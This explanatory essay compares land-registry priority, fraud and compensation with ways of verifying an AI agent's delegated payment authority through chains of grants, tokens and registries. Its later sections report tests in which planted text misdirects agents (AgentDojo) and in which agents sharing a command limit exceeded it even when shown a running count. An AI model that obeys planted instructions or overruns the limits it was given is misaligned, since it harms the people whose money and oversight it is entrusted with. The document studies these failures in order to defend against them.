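Under an American-style race rule, buyers can gain priority over competing claims only by recording a deed they already have. A priority search at HM Land Registry lets buyers secure that priority before they pay, and the registry advises them to request one at least five business days before completing the purchase.

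The protection covers only buyers, tenants and lenders who give something of value, so a person receiving land as a gift can't use it. It also can't be extended. A buyer whose sale is running late can request a second search, but that starts a new period of protection and gives no priority over applications that arrived before it.

Once the buyer has applied for registration, the registry protects the buyer's legal position from the day it received the application. This protection matters because registration can take months. HM Land Registry completed half of its applications to change existing titles within eight days in 2025-26, but at the end of March 2026, 587,000 applications were still waiting, equal to between six and seven weeks of new applications. For each major type, 95% of the waiting applications were no more than 8.9 months old. The equivalent figure was 11.9 months a year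 earlier and nearly 20 months at the peak in 2023.

A buyer who wants to live in the house may hardly notice the delay, but it is more of a problem for one who wants to resell. Suppose Ellis buys registered land from Brandt and agrees to sell it to Flores before the registry has changed the entry. Ellis can't prove ownership with an official copy of the register because it still names Brandt. HM Land Registry advises a buyer like Flores to get a copy of Brandt's entry, a search showing Ellis's pending application, and a copy of the transfer from Brandt to Ellis. Checking these documents means tracing a short chain of title, which the registration system was designed to make unnecessary.

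The registry will fast-track an application if the delay is causing problems. It received about 424,000 fast-track requests in 2025-26 and dealt with 95.6% of them within ten working days. That figure slightly overstates its speed, because it includes cases in which the registry had only asked for more information.

A priority search would be an odd thing to copy for agents. It stops later dealings from interfering with a purchase the owner has already agreed to. If a bank could reserve Ana's permission for 30 days, she could not withdraw it during that time, yet withdrawal is what the bank needs to know about. A hold of a few seconds while one payment goes through might be reasonable. This too is an inference from the land rules, which nobody wrote with agents in mind.

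### Fraud and compensation

Registered land attracts criminals partly because a false entry is valuable. In one case that HM Land Registry describes, somebody applied to transfer a bungalow worth £360,000. The owners had signed up for a free service that emails them when someone applies to change an entry. They visited the bungalow and found new locks and a For Sale sign. The registry cancelled the application.

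Such cases seem to be rare. In 2024-25 the registry received 4,429,092 applications to create or update entries and identified 86 as fraudulent, or about one in 51,500. It made four payments for fraud that year, totalling £398,964. In 2025-26 it prevented 63 fraudulent registrations. HM Land Registry's annual report gives the value of the property protected that year as more than £63 million on one page and about £60 million on another.

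Fraud payments rose in 2025-26. The registry paid £779,088 on five claims for fraud and forgery, plus £153,798 in legal and other costs. The largest payment, £580,183, was for a forged transfer. Fraud made up less than 1% of the claims paid but 38% of the money.

All compensation, for innocent mistakes as well as fraud, came to £2.4 million, or about half a penny for every pound the registry collected in fees. The figures come from an unaudited appendix, and the financial review in the same report gives a lower total of £1.6 million. Either total is a much smaller share of fees than the 4.4% of premiums that American title insurers spend on claims, but the comparison isn't quite fair because English buyers also pay conveyancers, whose checks prevent some of the losses.

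None of these figures measures how much fraud there is. The 86 applications are only the ones that somebody caught. A successful fraud looks like any other entry until the real owner notices, which may take years if the owner lives abroad or lets the house to tenants. Payments come later still, because the registry has to investigate the fraud and correct the entry, and HM Land Registry notes that a payment may relate to an application from an earlier year. In 2025-26 the registry received nine new fraud claims for a total of £6.0 million, more than six times what it spent on fraud claims that year. Some will probably settle for less, or for nothing.

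With help from government actuaries, HM Land Registry has set aside £33.7 million for claims over errors that are already in the register but that nobody has reported, whether they came from fraud or honest mistakes. In extreme scenarios, the figure could be as low as £18.8 million or as high as £49.4 million. The registry says the figure is uncertain because it does not know how many such errors there are.

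## Checking an agent's authority by following the chain of grants

Ana's bank can check a delegation chain much as a title searcher checks deeds, by confirming that everyone who passed something on had received it first. The comparison is an inference, and it is imperfect because a title searcher, unlike the bank, doesn't expect each owner to pass on less than the last one did.

### Seven checks

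The procedure below comes mainly from a nine-item checklist in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026). OAuth is a family of standards that many websites use to let an app act for a user with limited permission. The verifier refuses the request if any check fails.

1. Get the public key of whoever made the root grant from a source the verifier already trusts. A key that arrives with the chain proves nothing, because a forger can create a key and sign with it.
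2. Check the signature on every grant, using the grantor's key.
3. Check that the recipient of each grant is the grantor of the next.
4. Check that no grant exceeds the one before it in actions, amounts or time.
5. Check that every grant is still in force, meaning that it has not expired and nobody has withdrawn it.
6. Check that the sender of the request holds the last recipient's secret key.
7. Check that the final grant covers this particular request.

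The second step requires the bank to have each grantor's public key. Some designs put the recipient's public key in the grant itself. Once the bank trusts Ana's key, it gets the planning agent's key from her grant, the purchasing agent's from the next grant, and so on. For the sixth step, the payment agent signs a fresh message with its request, and the bank checks the signature against the key in the last grant, so a thief who had copied the token but not the secret key would fail the check.

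Suppose the purchasing agent may buy only from two suppliers, Alder and Birch, and the payment agent may buy only from Alder. The table shows the checks for the $380 payment to Alder, then for a request to pay $380 to a third supplier, Cedar. Before the second request, the purchasing agent signed a grant letting the payment agent spend up to $400 at Cedar until 13:00.

| Check | Payment to Alder | Payment to Cedar |
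|---|---|---|
| 1. Root's key | The bank has Ana's key from her employer | Same |
| 2. Signatures | All three are genuine | All three are genuine |
| 3. Recipients and grantors | They match | They match |
| 4. Narrowing | Amounts, suppliers and deadlines all shrink | Fails: the purchasing agent may not buy from Cedar |
| 5. Still in force | No grant has expired, and the bank knows of no withdrawal | Not reached |
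| 6. Sender's key | The payment agent proves it has the key | Not reached |
| 7. Match to request | $380 is under $400, the supplier is Alder, and it is 12:40 | Not reached |

The bank pays Alder but refuses to pay Cedar, because the purchasing agent never had the authority it granted for the Cedar payment, just as Parker never owned the Brooklyn Bridge he sold. If the bank had read only the last grant, the Cedar request would have looked valid, since the amount, the supplier and the time all fit.

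The bank can do most of this with only the chain and the request. It needs an outside source to get Ana's key and to find out whether any grant has been withdrawn.

### What the token has to contain

A bank can run these checks only if the token contains enough of the chain, and designs vary a lot in how much they include. RFC 8693, the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, has an "act" (actor) field. In Ana's case, the token would name Ana as its subject, and the "act" field would name the payment agent, with the purchasing agent nested inside it and the planning agent inside that.

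Under the standard, the earlier names are for information only and may not be used to decide access, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The bank may consider Ana and the payment agent, but it may not base its approval on the involvement of a particular purchasing agent. Liu and colleagues add that "act" identifies the agents without recording the limits at each step. The issuing server also writes the list by itself, so the list contains no evidence that the agents agreed to anything.

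Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes a fuller list. OpenID Connect is a login standard built on OAuth, and the OIDC-A extension would add a record of each delegation. A simplified token for the Alder payment might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "login.lab.example",
  "sub": "payment-agent",
  "aud": "bank.example",
  "exp": "13:00",
  "delegation_chain": [
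    { "iss": "login.lab.example",
      "sub": "ana", "aud": "planning-agent",
      "delegated_at": "11:00", "scope": "pay",
      "constraints": { "max_usd": 5000, "suppliers": "any",
                       "until": "18:00" } },
    { "iss": "login.lab.example",
      "sub": "planning-agent", "aud": "purchasing-agent",
      "delegated_at": "11:10", "scope": "pay",
      "constraints": { "max_usd": 1200, "suppliers": ["Alder", "Birch"],
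                       "until": "15:00" } },
    { "iss": "login.lab.example",
      "sub": "purchasing-agent", "aud": "payment-agent",
      "delegated_at": "11:20", "scope": "pay",
      "constraints": { "max_usd": 400, "suppliers": ["Alder"],
                       "until": "13:00" } }
  ]
}
```

The first four fields describe the token as a whole. "Iss" is the server that issued it, "sub" is the agent it describes, "aud" is the service meant to read it, and "exp" is when it expires. Inside the chain, "sub" is whoever gave the permission and "aud" is whoever received it, so the third check compares each "aud" with the next "sub". "Scope" names the permitted kind of action, and "constraints" holds any other limits. A real token would also include the server's signature and details such as the agent's model and provider, and its times would be written as a count of seconds.

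Each delegation must include its scope and time, but constraints and signatures on the individual steps are optional. Without those signatures, the bank has only the issuing server's record as evidence of what the planning agent did.

Comparing scopes can also be hard. In Nagabhushanaradhya's example, a user gives one agent the scopes "email" and "calendar", and that agent gives another "calendar:view". A person can see that this is a narrower permission, but a program that looked for "calendar:view" in the first list wouldn't find it. The verifier has to know in advance that access to a calendar includes viewing it.

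### Evidence from each agent

Several proposals from 2026 would let the verifier rely on more than the server's statement. Liu and colleagues have submitted theirs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is only a draft and will expire on 8 December 2026 unless they update it.

In the draft, each record of a delegation names the giver and the receiver. The issuing server must sign the record, and the agent passing on the permission should sign too but isn't required to. If somebody broke into the laboratory's server and wrote a record in which the purchasing agent gives $400 to a stranger's agent, the server's signature would be genuine, but the thief couldn't produce the purchasing agent's. A bank that required both signatures would detect the forgery. The second signature also makes it hard for the purchasing agent to deny a grant it made.

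Liu and colleagues criticize the existing standard because a service sees the final permission but can't tell whether the agents in between narrowed or expanded it. But their own draft doesn't require its records to include the permission at each step. In the simplest version, the permission appears only in the token's overall scope field. A bank would then see the payment agent's $400 but not the $1,200 or the $5,000, and would have to trust that the server had compared the amounts.

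Prasad and colleagues offer a choice between "declared" chains, in which the server vouches for the order of the agents, and "verified" chains, in which each agent also signs a proof of its own step. The proof covers the agent's place in the chain and the service it intends to call next. The server then computes a short fingerprint from this proof and the previous fingerprint, so changing an early step would invalidate every later fingerprint. This makes it harder to join genuine links into a false chain. It also helps in a dispute, if someone has kept the proofs.

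Even a verified chain in this design mainly establishes who acted. It has no standard place for Ana's dollar limits, and Prasad and colleagues warn that a valid chain doesn't mean the request is authorized. They also wrote in an April version of the draft that a valid token proves only one accepted path. The purchasing agent could have started another chain at the same time, and the bank would not see it.

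### Recording a chain and narrowing it

*Bounded Agents* warns that recording a chain of grants does not narrow the authority passed along it. A record helps an investigator find out which agent spent the money. Narrowing matters more if an attacker has taken control of the agent through planted text, because it limits how much the agent can spend.

*Bounded Agents* would have software outside the agents do the narrowing. At each step, the software combines the permission that an agent received with the permission that its role allows, using this rule:

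S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

R is the set of resources an agent may use, A the kinds of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle. The symbol ∩ denotes the items that appear in both sets. If the planning agent passes on permission to use Alder and Birch, and the laboratory lets purchasing agents use Birch and Cedar, the purchasing agent may use only Birch.

X is a list of pairs of actions that an agent may not combine, such as reading confidential documents and sending email outside the organisation. The symbol ∪ means that the software keeps everything on either list. As a result, no agent in the chain can have more permissions or fewer prohibitions than the one above it. The paper proves that the set of resources an agent could damage never grows from one step to the next. The proof requires each agent to inherit a count of what those above it have already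 used, because otherwise an agent that had used almost all its budget could give its helper a full one.

The rule also covers a grant that gives more authority than the grantor has. Suppose the purchasing agent's own permission ends at 15:00, but it gives the payment agent until 16:00. Taking the overlap cuts the deadline back to 15:00, and the bank can still approve a payment at 12:40. The stricter alternative is to reject the whole chain. This would block some harmless payments, but it seems the better policy for a bank, because an agent that grants more time than it has may be making worse mistakes elsewhere.

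Overlaps are easy to compute for lists, amounts and deadlines, but much harder for the small programs that some organisations use to express their policies. Liu and colleagues allow such programs in their delegation records, though they admit that checking whether one is stricter than another may be computationally intractable. In that case, they let the verifier rely on the server's signature. Simple limits are probably better for chains that outsiders need to check.

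Narrowing also can't fix a first grant that is too wide. In the longest example in Liu and colleagues' draft, a user clicks a button to let a shopping assistant "manage cart". The assistant gives a second agent permission for cart and inventory operations, and that agent gives a third permission to check the stock of a single item. The permissions get narrower at each step, but the user's screen never mentioned inventory. The token even records that the assistant stretched the user's words.

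### Grants that agents narrow themselves

An agent that needs a server to narrow each grant can't delegate when the server is down. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes and tests the Agent Identity Protocol, which lets agents narrow grants themselves. The human's system signs the first block of a token, which sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a block with tighter limits and signs it with its own key. No agent can alter an earlier block without invalidating a signature.

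In Prakash's example, a person's system signs a block that lets an orchestrator use search and email tools and spend up to $5 over 30 minutes. The orchestrator adds a block that gives a research agent only the search tool and a $1 budget for a query about climate policy. The research agent sends both blocks to the search service. The service looks up the public key of the person's system at a known web address, checks both signatures and the limits, and returns the results.

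AIP rejects the whole chain if any block widens a permission, raises the budget or extends the deadline. Prakash recommends four standard limits for most purposes (tools, budget, number of delegations and time), so a verifier rarely has to compare programs.

The budget is a ceiling for one token and does not track spending. In the example, the search service only checks that the stated budget isn't negative. That may be enough for a search costing a few cents, but a bank would have to make sure something compared the $380 with the $400.

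Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, take a more restrictive approach. An agent that wants to use a tool first asks a policy engine, a program that applies rules written by the system's developers. If the engine agrees, it issues a short-lived token for one action on one resource. The agent can delegate that token to another agent in the same session if the new grant obeys these rules:

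a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

The letters stand for the action, the resource, the number of calls allowed, the expiry time and the number of further delegations allowed. Marked letters belong to the new grant. The new grant must keep the same action and resource, and it cannot allow more calls or expire later. The number of further delegations must fall with each grant, so no chain can go on forever.

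These rules would be awkward for Ana. If the supplier were part of the resource, the purchasing agent couldn't narrow "Alder or Birch" to "Alder" by delegation, and the policy engine would have to issue a separate token.

AGENTCAP checks a chain by starting with the last grant and working back. At every step, it checks the signature, compares the grant with the one above it, and looks for withdrawals. It repeats these checks each time, even if the same chain passed a moment ago. The chain ends at the policy engine's key, so it shows that the engine approved the action but doesn't lead back to a human.

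The table compares the designs on three points that matter for the seven checks.

| Design | Limits recorded at each step | Signature on each step | Check on the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "act" field in RFC 8693 | No | No | Not part of the field |
| Nagabhushanaradhya's OIDC-A | Scope, and optionally other limits | Optional | Strong login recommended |
| Liu and colleagues' draft | Optional | Server's required, agent's recommended | Identity required, proof of key recommended |
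| Prasad and colleagues' draft | No | Agent's, in verified chains | Left to each organisation |
| Prakash's AIP | Yes | Grantor's | Left to the network connection |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AGENTCAP | Yes | Grantor's | Identity required |

Prakash acknowledges that an AIP token does not by itself stop a thief from using a copy before it expires, so a bank that accepted such tokens would have to add the sixth check itself.

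### What the tests measured

Prakash tested AIP on one Apple computer, using Python and Rust versions of the software. The first test measured how long it took to check chains with up to five delegations after the root grant, with 100 runs at each length.

| Delegations after the root grant | Token size (bytes) | Average checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 to 520 | 0.11 to 0.19 |
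| 2, as in Ana's chain | 1,172 to 1,316 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| 5 | 2,196 to 2,448 | 0.45 to 0.75 |

The lower figures are for Python and the higher ones for Rust. Each extra delegation added roughly the same amount of time and data. In ten further runs, two agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to carry out a delegated task. The runs took 2.75 seconds on average, of which AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds, or less than a thousandth.

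Prakash then tried six kinds of attack 100 times each: using a tool outside the permission, delegating too many times, presenting an expired token, using the wrong key, leaving the purpose of a delegation blank, and altering a token. AIP stopped all 600 attempts. A system using ordinary signed tokens stopped 400, missing the excessive delegations and the blank purposes, and a system without signatures stopped none.

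The comparison with ordinary tokens makes AIP look somewhat better than it should, because ordinary tokens have no delegation limit or purpose field to violate. The purpose rule is also easy to satisfy, since an agent can write "work" and pass. Trying each attack 100 times adds little evidence, because software that rejects an expired token once will normally reject it again. None of the attacks involved stealing a valid token.

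Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran AGENTCAP's checks 10,000 times and found a median time of 0.15 milliseconds for a three-level chain. In controlled scenarios, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. They also ran 593 software tests covering delegation, withdrawal and other functions. These results suggest that the rules work as written, but nine attempts chosen by the designers are a poor guide to what a determined attacker would try.

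Their larger experiment used AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which text is planted to misdirect an agent. Across 949 attacked tasks, AGENTCAP cut the share of successful attacks from 33.2% to zero with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. Each figure comes from a single run. AGENTCAP also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them, by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 with GPT-4o.

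This experiment mostly tested AGENTCAP's other rules, such as one that blocks payments to a recipient whose name came only from untrusted text. Such a rule may catch some of the cases that chain checking misses, in which planted text steers an agent that stays within its limits.

Neither project tested a chain between separate organisations. Prakash's programs exchanged messages within one machine, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run systems to future work. In practice, the bank might have to wait for a key from the laboratory's server, or the server might be down. One organisation's clock might reach 13:00 before the other's, and their software might define laboratory supplies differently. The timings do show that signatures are unlikely to be the main source of delay in a payment.

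A more basic problem is that many services may not check anything. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. None of the servers authenticated their callers. The protocol now supports OAuth but doesn't require it.

### What a full chain discloses

A complete chain lets the bank check everything, but it also reveals a good deal about Ana's laboratory. The bank would learn that Ana approved $5,000 of spending, that one of her agents could spend up to $1,200, and that the laboratory also buys from Birch. If Alder learned this, it might reconsider its prices.

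Liu and colleagues warn that a chain can reveal the user's identity, and which agents work together, to every later organisation in it. If the token includes evidence of consent, it may also show what was on the user's screen. They recommend pseudonyms for agents and, where possible, a different identifier for the user in each organisation. Nagabhushanaradhya notes that chains may also expose how a company is organised. Deeds archives have the same drawback because anyone can read them, but an agent might delegate hundreds of times a day, while landowners sell every few years.

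Long chains also make tokens large. Liu and colleagues estimate that each delegation in their format adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five delegations, their suggested maximum, can add as much as 5 kilobytes. Many web servers accept only about 8 kilobytes in the part of a message that holds the token. The draft therefore allows a short token with a link to the full chain on the issuing server, though fetching the chain takes an extra request.

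Prasad and colleagues deal with privacy by offering three levels of disclosure. They illustrate each with a case:

- Full disclosure suits an emergency change to critical infrastructure, where every system along the way needs to see that an engineer asked for the change and that a commander and a security officer approved it.
- Partial disclosure suits a confidential review of a takeover, where the chief executive may see most of the chain but the teams involved may not know about each other.
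- Disclosure of the current actor alone suits a bank's wire payments, which pass through separate services for sanctions, fraud and spending limits. The fraud service needs to know only that the request came from the sanctions service.

The issuing server can still read the whole chain at every level. Each token also has an identifier that stays the same throughout a job, so organisations that compare their records can tell which requests were part of it.

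Hiding part of a chain reduces what the recipient can check. Prasad and colleagues say that a service must treat hidden agents as unavailable and not guess who they were. If Ana's bank saw only the payment agent, it could confirm the sender's key and compare $380 with the $400 limit, but it couldn't compare that limit with the $1,200 or the $5,000. It would have to trust that the server that issued the token had followed the rest of the chain.

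## Checking an agent's authority against a registry

Ana's bank could look up the payment agent in a registry instead of reading the chain. Engineers use "registry" for at least three kinds of service, and only one of them, a record of authority, resembles a land register.

| Service | What it shows | Is it enough to approve the $380 payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | That an agent exists, and who runs it | No |
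| Status service | Whether a particular token is still valid | Only if whoever issued the token got its limits right |
| Record of authority | What an agent may do now, and for whom | Yes, if the record is correct and keeps track of spending |

### Directories of agents

Several large software companies offer directories of agents. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, describes its Agent Registry as a private catalogue where staff can find their organisation's agents and tools. Microsoft and Google also have registries, according to the technology news site InfoQ (2026). Microsoft's directory automatically lists agents that a company builds with certain Microsoft products (*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, 2025). Ana's employer might use a directory like this to count its purchasing agents.

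Other directories work between organisations. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to an internet domain name. A registration authority would confirm that the agent's operator controls the domain, then issue certificates for the agent. Ana's bank could use this to confirm that the payment agent comes from the laboratory. But *TessIndex* (2026), which proposes a fuller identity record, describes the Agent Name Service as mainly a way to name agents and find them securely.

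An agent's entry in a directory doesn't prove that it has permission to do anything. The payment agent would have the same entry at 12:40, when it may spend $400, and at 13:01, when it may spend nothing. Blackburn and colleagues include a registration record for each agent in their design, but specify that it establishes what the agent is, not what it may do. Many organisations use a standard called SCIM to create, update and remove accounts across their systems. SCIM could do the same for agents, but Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note that it provides neither authentication nor authorization in their NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

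A directory can also be out of date about the agent itself. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that was approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments, without any change to its code. They also warn about "shadow agents", which use an organisation's tools without being registered.

### Asking whether a token is still valid

A status service keeps track of tokens instead of agents. The usual method on the web is token introspection, which Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, set out as an internet standard. The verifier sends the token to an authorization server, usually the one that issued it, and gets back a short description. For the payment agent's token, a simplified reply might look like this:

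```
{
  "active": true,
  "client_id": "payment-agent",
  "username": "ana",
  "scope": "pay",
  "aud": "bank.example",
  "exp": "13:00"
}
```

The only required field in the server's response is "active". A value of "true" generally means that this server issued the token, nobody has revoked it, and it has not expired. If the token isn't active, the server returns "false" and should give no reason, so the bank couldn't tell whether Ana had withdrawn her permission or somebody had made up the token. The bank has to identify itself before it can ask, because otherwise an attacker could submit guesses until it found an active token.

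A token can be active even if it was issued wrongly. If the server had given the payment agent a $4,000 limit by mistake, the token would still be active. Richer requires the server to make every check that applies to its tokens, such as the signature and expiry time, and warns that a verifier could make a wrong decision if the server skipped one. The checks he lists don't include comparing each grant with the one before it. A token can also stay active after an earlier grant is cancelled, because cancelling one token doesn't necessarily cancel those exchanged for it.

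### Looking up the authority itself

The Provable Authority protocol, which Blackburn and colleagues designed for ChainIT, goes further by having each organisation keep a current record of who may act for it, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long. A separate entry for each agent shows who gave it authority, which suppliers it may pay, how much it may spend, and whether it may delegate further. To change or withdraw a grant, the organisation adds a new entry without changing the old one. The old entries are worth keeping because current permissions don't always determine whom a later revocation should affect.

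In their worked example, Acme Corp lets its finance director, Jane, approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. Jane lets a procurement agent pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent wants to pay a vendor's $3,800 invoice, and the protocol handles it roughly like this:

1. **Fix the details.** Software puts the payer, payee, account, amount and other details into a standard form and computes a short fingerprint from them. If anybody changes the account number later, the fingerprint won't match and the process has to start again.
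2. **Resolve the authority.** A rules engine confirms that this is the registered agent, that Acme's record still supports Jane's grant, and that the vendor and the amount are within its limits.
3. **Check how fresh the evidence is.** The software makes sure that its information about withdrawals, sanctions and so on is recent enough to rely on.
4. **Reserve capacity.** A ledger sets aside $3,800 of the agent's monthly $25,000.
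5. **Issue a single-use credential.** It covers only this payment, lasts for seconds or minutes, and works only with the agent's current key.
6. **Act.** The payment service computes the fingerprint again from the instruction it is about to send. If everything matches, it uses up the credential, sends the payment and records the result.

The agent can only propose payments from Acme's bank account. If it proposed paying $50,000 to a new vendor, Jane and a second approver would have to approve that exact payment, and their approval would not change the agent's limits.

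For the third step, the software may use a signed copy of the status information if the copy passes this test:

current time − time of copy ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the organisation's policy)

Suppose the copy dates from 12:30 and it is now 12:40. If the limit for this level of risk is 15 minutes but Acme's policy allows only five, the copy is too old and the software has to get a live answer. High-risk payments, such as those to a new payee, always need a live answer. Other evidence has its own age limits, so a sanctions check can be too old even when the answer about Jane's authority is current.

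The fourth step matters when requests arrive together. In the example, the agent later makes two $4,000 requests at the same moment, with $5,000 left for the month. If two servers each read the balance, both could approve a request. The ledger takes the requests one at a time, so one gets its reservation and the other fails. An English home buyer's priority search also makes a reservation before payment, but it lasts 30 working days.

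Blackburn and colleagues report no tests of the protocol's speed, reliability or resistance to attack, so the design remains plausible but unproven. They argue that the cryptographic work for each check stays about the same, because a verifier needs to trust only a limited set of ChainIT's keys, not every agent's.

Ana's case is also harder than Jane's because Jane's agent is not allowed to delegate. For a lookup to work with Ana's agents, the planning agent and the purchasing agent would each have to get their grants recorded before the payment agent could use its $400.

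ChainIT's protocol also differs from a land register, where an entry itself establishes ownership. The protocol doesn't give its entries that power. Blackburn and colleagues describe them as structured evidence, which doesn't guarantee that a court will enforce anything.

### Two grants from one budget

Signed chains can't protect a shared budget, as the purchasing agent's four $400 grants showed. If the planning agent gives two purchasing agents $3,000 each out of its $5,000, together they can spend $6,000, but both chains pass because narrowing limits each grant separately:

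g₁ ≤ B and g₂ ≤ B

Here g₁ and g₂ are the two grants and B is the budget. To protect the budget, somebody has to limit the total that the agents actually spend, s₁ and s₂:

s₁ + s₂ ≤ B

A bank that receives only one of the two chains can't check the total. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that two agents can hold the same narrow permission when only one may use what is left, and that offline narrowing can't determine which. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves a general version. If agents check only their own spending, two agents' payments can each be valid from the same starting point and together exceed the budget. Prakash leaves the total to whatever software runs the agents. His tokens can record what each task cost, but only afterwards, which would help an auditor more than it would help Ana.

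A shared record can catch the problem when the planning agent makes the second grant or when someone tries to spend the money. Alternatively, the planning agent can divide the budget into fixed shares. The table shows what would happen if the first agent asked to spend $2,800 and the second then asked to spend $2,500.

| Method | The two grants | First request, $2,800 | Second request, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
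| Signed chains only | Both pass | Paid | Paid, for a total of $5,300 |
| Record checks each grant | The second fails, because only $2,000 is left to give | Paid | Refused, because the second agent has no grant |
| Record checks each payment | Both pass | Paid | Refused, because only $2,200 is left |
| Fixed shares | $2,500 each | Refused, although nobody has spent anything yet | Paid |

*L3M* (2026) describes software that runs groups of agents and checks each grant. The software looks up what the parent agent has left and blocks any larger loan to a new agent. When the new agent finishes its work, its loan goes back to the parent. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets and describes a way to get a similar result inside a single program. An agent that hands over part of its budget loses that part, and the programming language rejects any code in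 which the agent tries to spend it anyway. This works well for a developer, but a bank outside the program would have no way to see it.

A land register exposes a second sale in much the same way, because a later buyer will find the first buyer's name on the entry once the first has registered. A budget may be the part of Ana's authority that most resembles land, though this is an inference, because two agents can't spend the same dollar even though both can have permission to buy from Alder. But a second grant isn't necessarily wrong, as a second sale is. Ana might be happy for both agents to have $3,000 if she expects neither to need all of it. In that case it makes more sense to check the payments than the grants.

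Branches that merge cause a related problem. Suppose two agents each pass a third agent a $1,000 grant, both drawn from the same $1,000. The third agent then has two valid chains but only $1,000 to spend. Zhu and Wang track where each unit of the budget came from, so that the software doesn't count it twice.

Ana needs a record that can block a payment, because letting agents see the balance isn't enough to stop them from overspending. Heng gave a team of three agents a task with a shared limit of 20 commands, and the team exceeded the limit in all five runs. When Heng showed the agents a running count, they still exceeded the limit in four runs out of five. When software outside the agents refused the 21st command, they never exceeded it. Five runs is a small sample, but the result makes sense because none of the agents was responsible for the total.

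A record that can block payments may still allow more than the budget permits. Zhu and Wang describe a budget of two payments, shared equally between agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the confirmation gets lost, so the software in charge treats A as failed and returns A's share to the pool. B spends that share too. Then A's original payment goes through, making three payments from a budget of two.

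To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep A's share reserved until there is reliable evidence of whether the payment happened. Blackburn and colleagues similarly require the software to find out what happened to a payment before trying again. Zhu and Wang tested their method with simulated crashes, repeated messages and lost connections, and spending stayed within the budget each time, but they didn't test it on a live payment system. One drawback is that A's share stays locked if nobody can ever find out whether the payment happened.

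### What a lookup costs

The most obvious drawback of a registry lookup is delay. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose tokens that services can check by following the chain. A lookup would make those tokens easier to revoke but add a network call to each transaction, which they think is acceptable in most cases because network access is common. They give no timings to support this judgment. It seems reasonable for a $380 order that will take days to arrive, but less so for an agent that calls a tool hundreds of times a minute.

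Whether a registry lookup is slower than following the chain depends on how fast the system checks the chain. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) reports a test of 1,200 requests in which each extra delegation added about 14 milliseconds. Prakash's software checked a chain of five delegations in less than one millisecond. A call to a distant server typically takes tens of milliseconds, so a lookup would be far slower than Prakash's checks but might take about as long as the first system needs for a chain of several delegations.

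The bank could save time by reusing a recent answer. Richer allows this, but a revoked token could then keep working longer, until the bank asks again. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services may want to ask every time, which means more traffic and more work for the server.

The bank also depends on whoever runs the registry. If the registry is down, the bank has to refuse the payment or rely on old information. Richer says a server that can't determine a token's status should report it as inactive. Similarly, the ChainIT protocol described by Blackburn and colleagues would hold, review or deny a payment when it couldn't get a fresh answer. This cautious approach is safe, but an outage could stop every payment that needs the registry.

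Better software can't fully solve this. Zhu and Wang show that if two groups of agents lose contact with each other, neither can safely spend money from a common pool, because neither can tell whether the other has already spent it. A group that has lost contact can safely spend only what the system set aside for it beforehand. The main advantage of fixed shares is that they set this money aside, although they also cause the system to refuse some spending when plenty of money is left.

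Wrong entries are another danger, whether they come from an attack or an honest mistake, because every verifier that consults one will rely on it. An attacker who can change an agent's entry can fool every bank that looks up the agent, without any agent's secret keys. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't eliminate the risk of bad data or of a break-in at ChainIT itself. Land registries have this weakness too, but a registrar examines the documents before changing an entry, and the state compensates many of the people who lose out through errors. ChainIT's protocol includes no comparable guarantee.

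Lookups also change who learns about Ana's business. The bank can learn less from a lookup than from a full chain, but the registry's operator learns which agents are active and when, and if it reserves money, it also learns how much they spend. Richer's specification lets the server give each verifier only the information it needs and use a different identifier for Ana with each one, which protects her privacy from the verifiers but not from the operator.

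The issuer can reduce this problem by publishing a list that compresses the status of thousands or millions of tokens into one small file, often with a single bit for each token. The bank downloads the whole file, so the issuer doesn't learn which token the bank is checking. A standard for these lists, the IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)*, was with the organisation's editors in June 2026. A list only shows whether a token is still valid, so the bank can't use it to reserve $380.

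### Registries run by different firms

A buyer of land knows which register to consult because the land is in a particular place. An agent's authority has no location, so the bank needs another way to find the right registry, which Richer's standard doesn't specify. The bank can't rely on an address that comes with the token, because a forger could set up a registry that approves everything. It needs its own list of trusted registries, just as it needs a trusted source for Ana's key. The list would be short if everyone used the same company, but then everyone would depend on that company.

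Connections between registries are at an early stage. In April 2026, InfoQ reported that AWS planned to let customers search several registries as if they were one. That would help people find agents, but it wouldn't determine what those agents are allowed to do. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service involved trace the authority back to a human.

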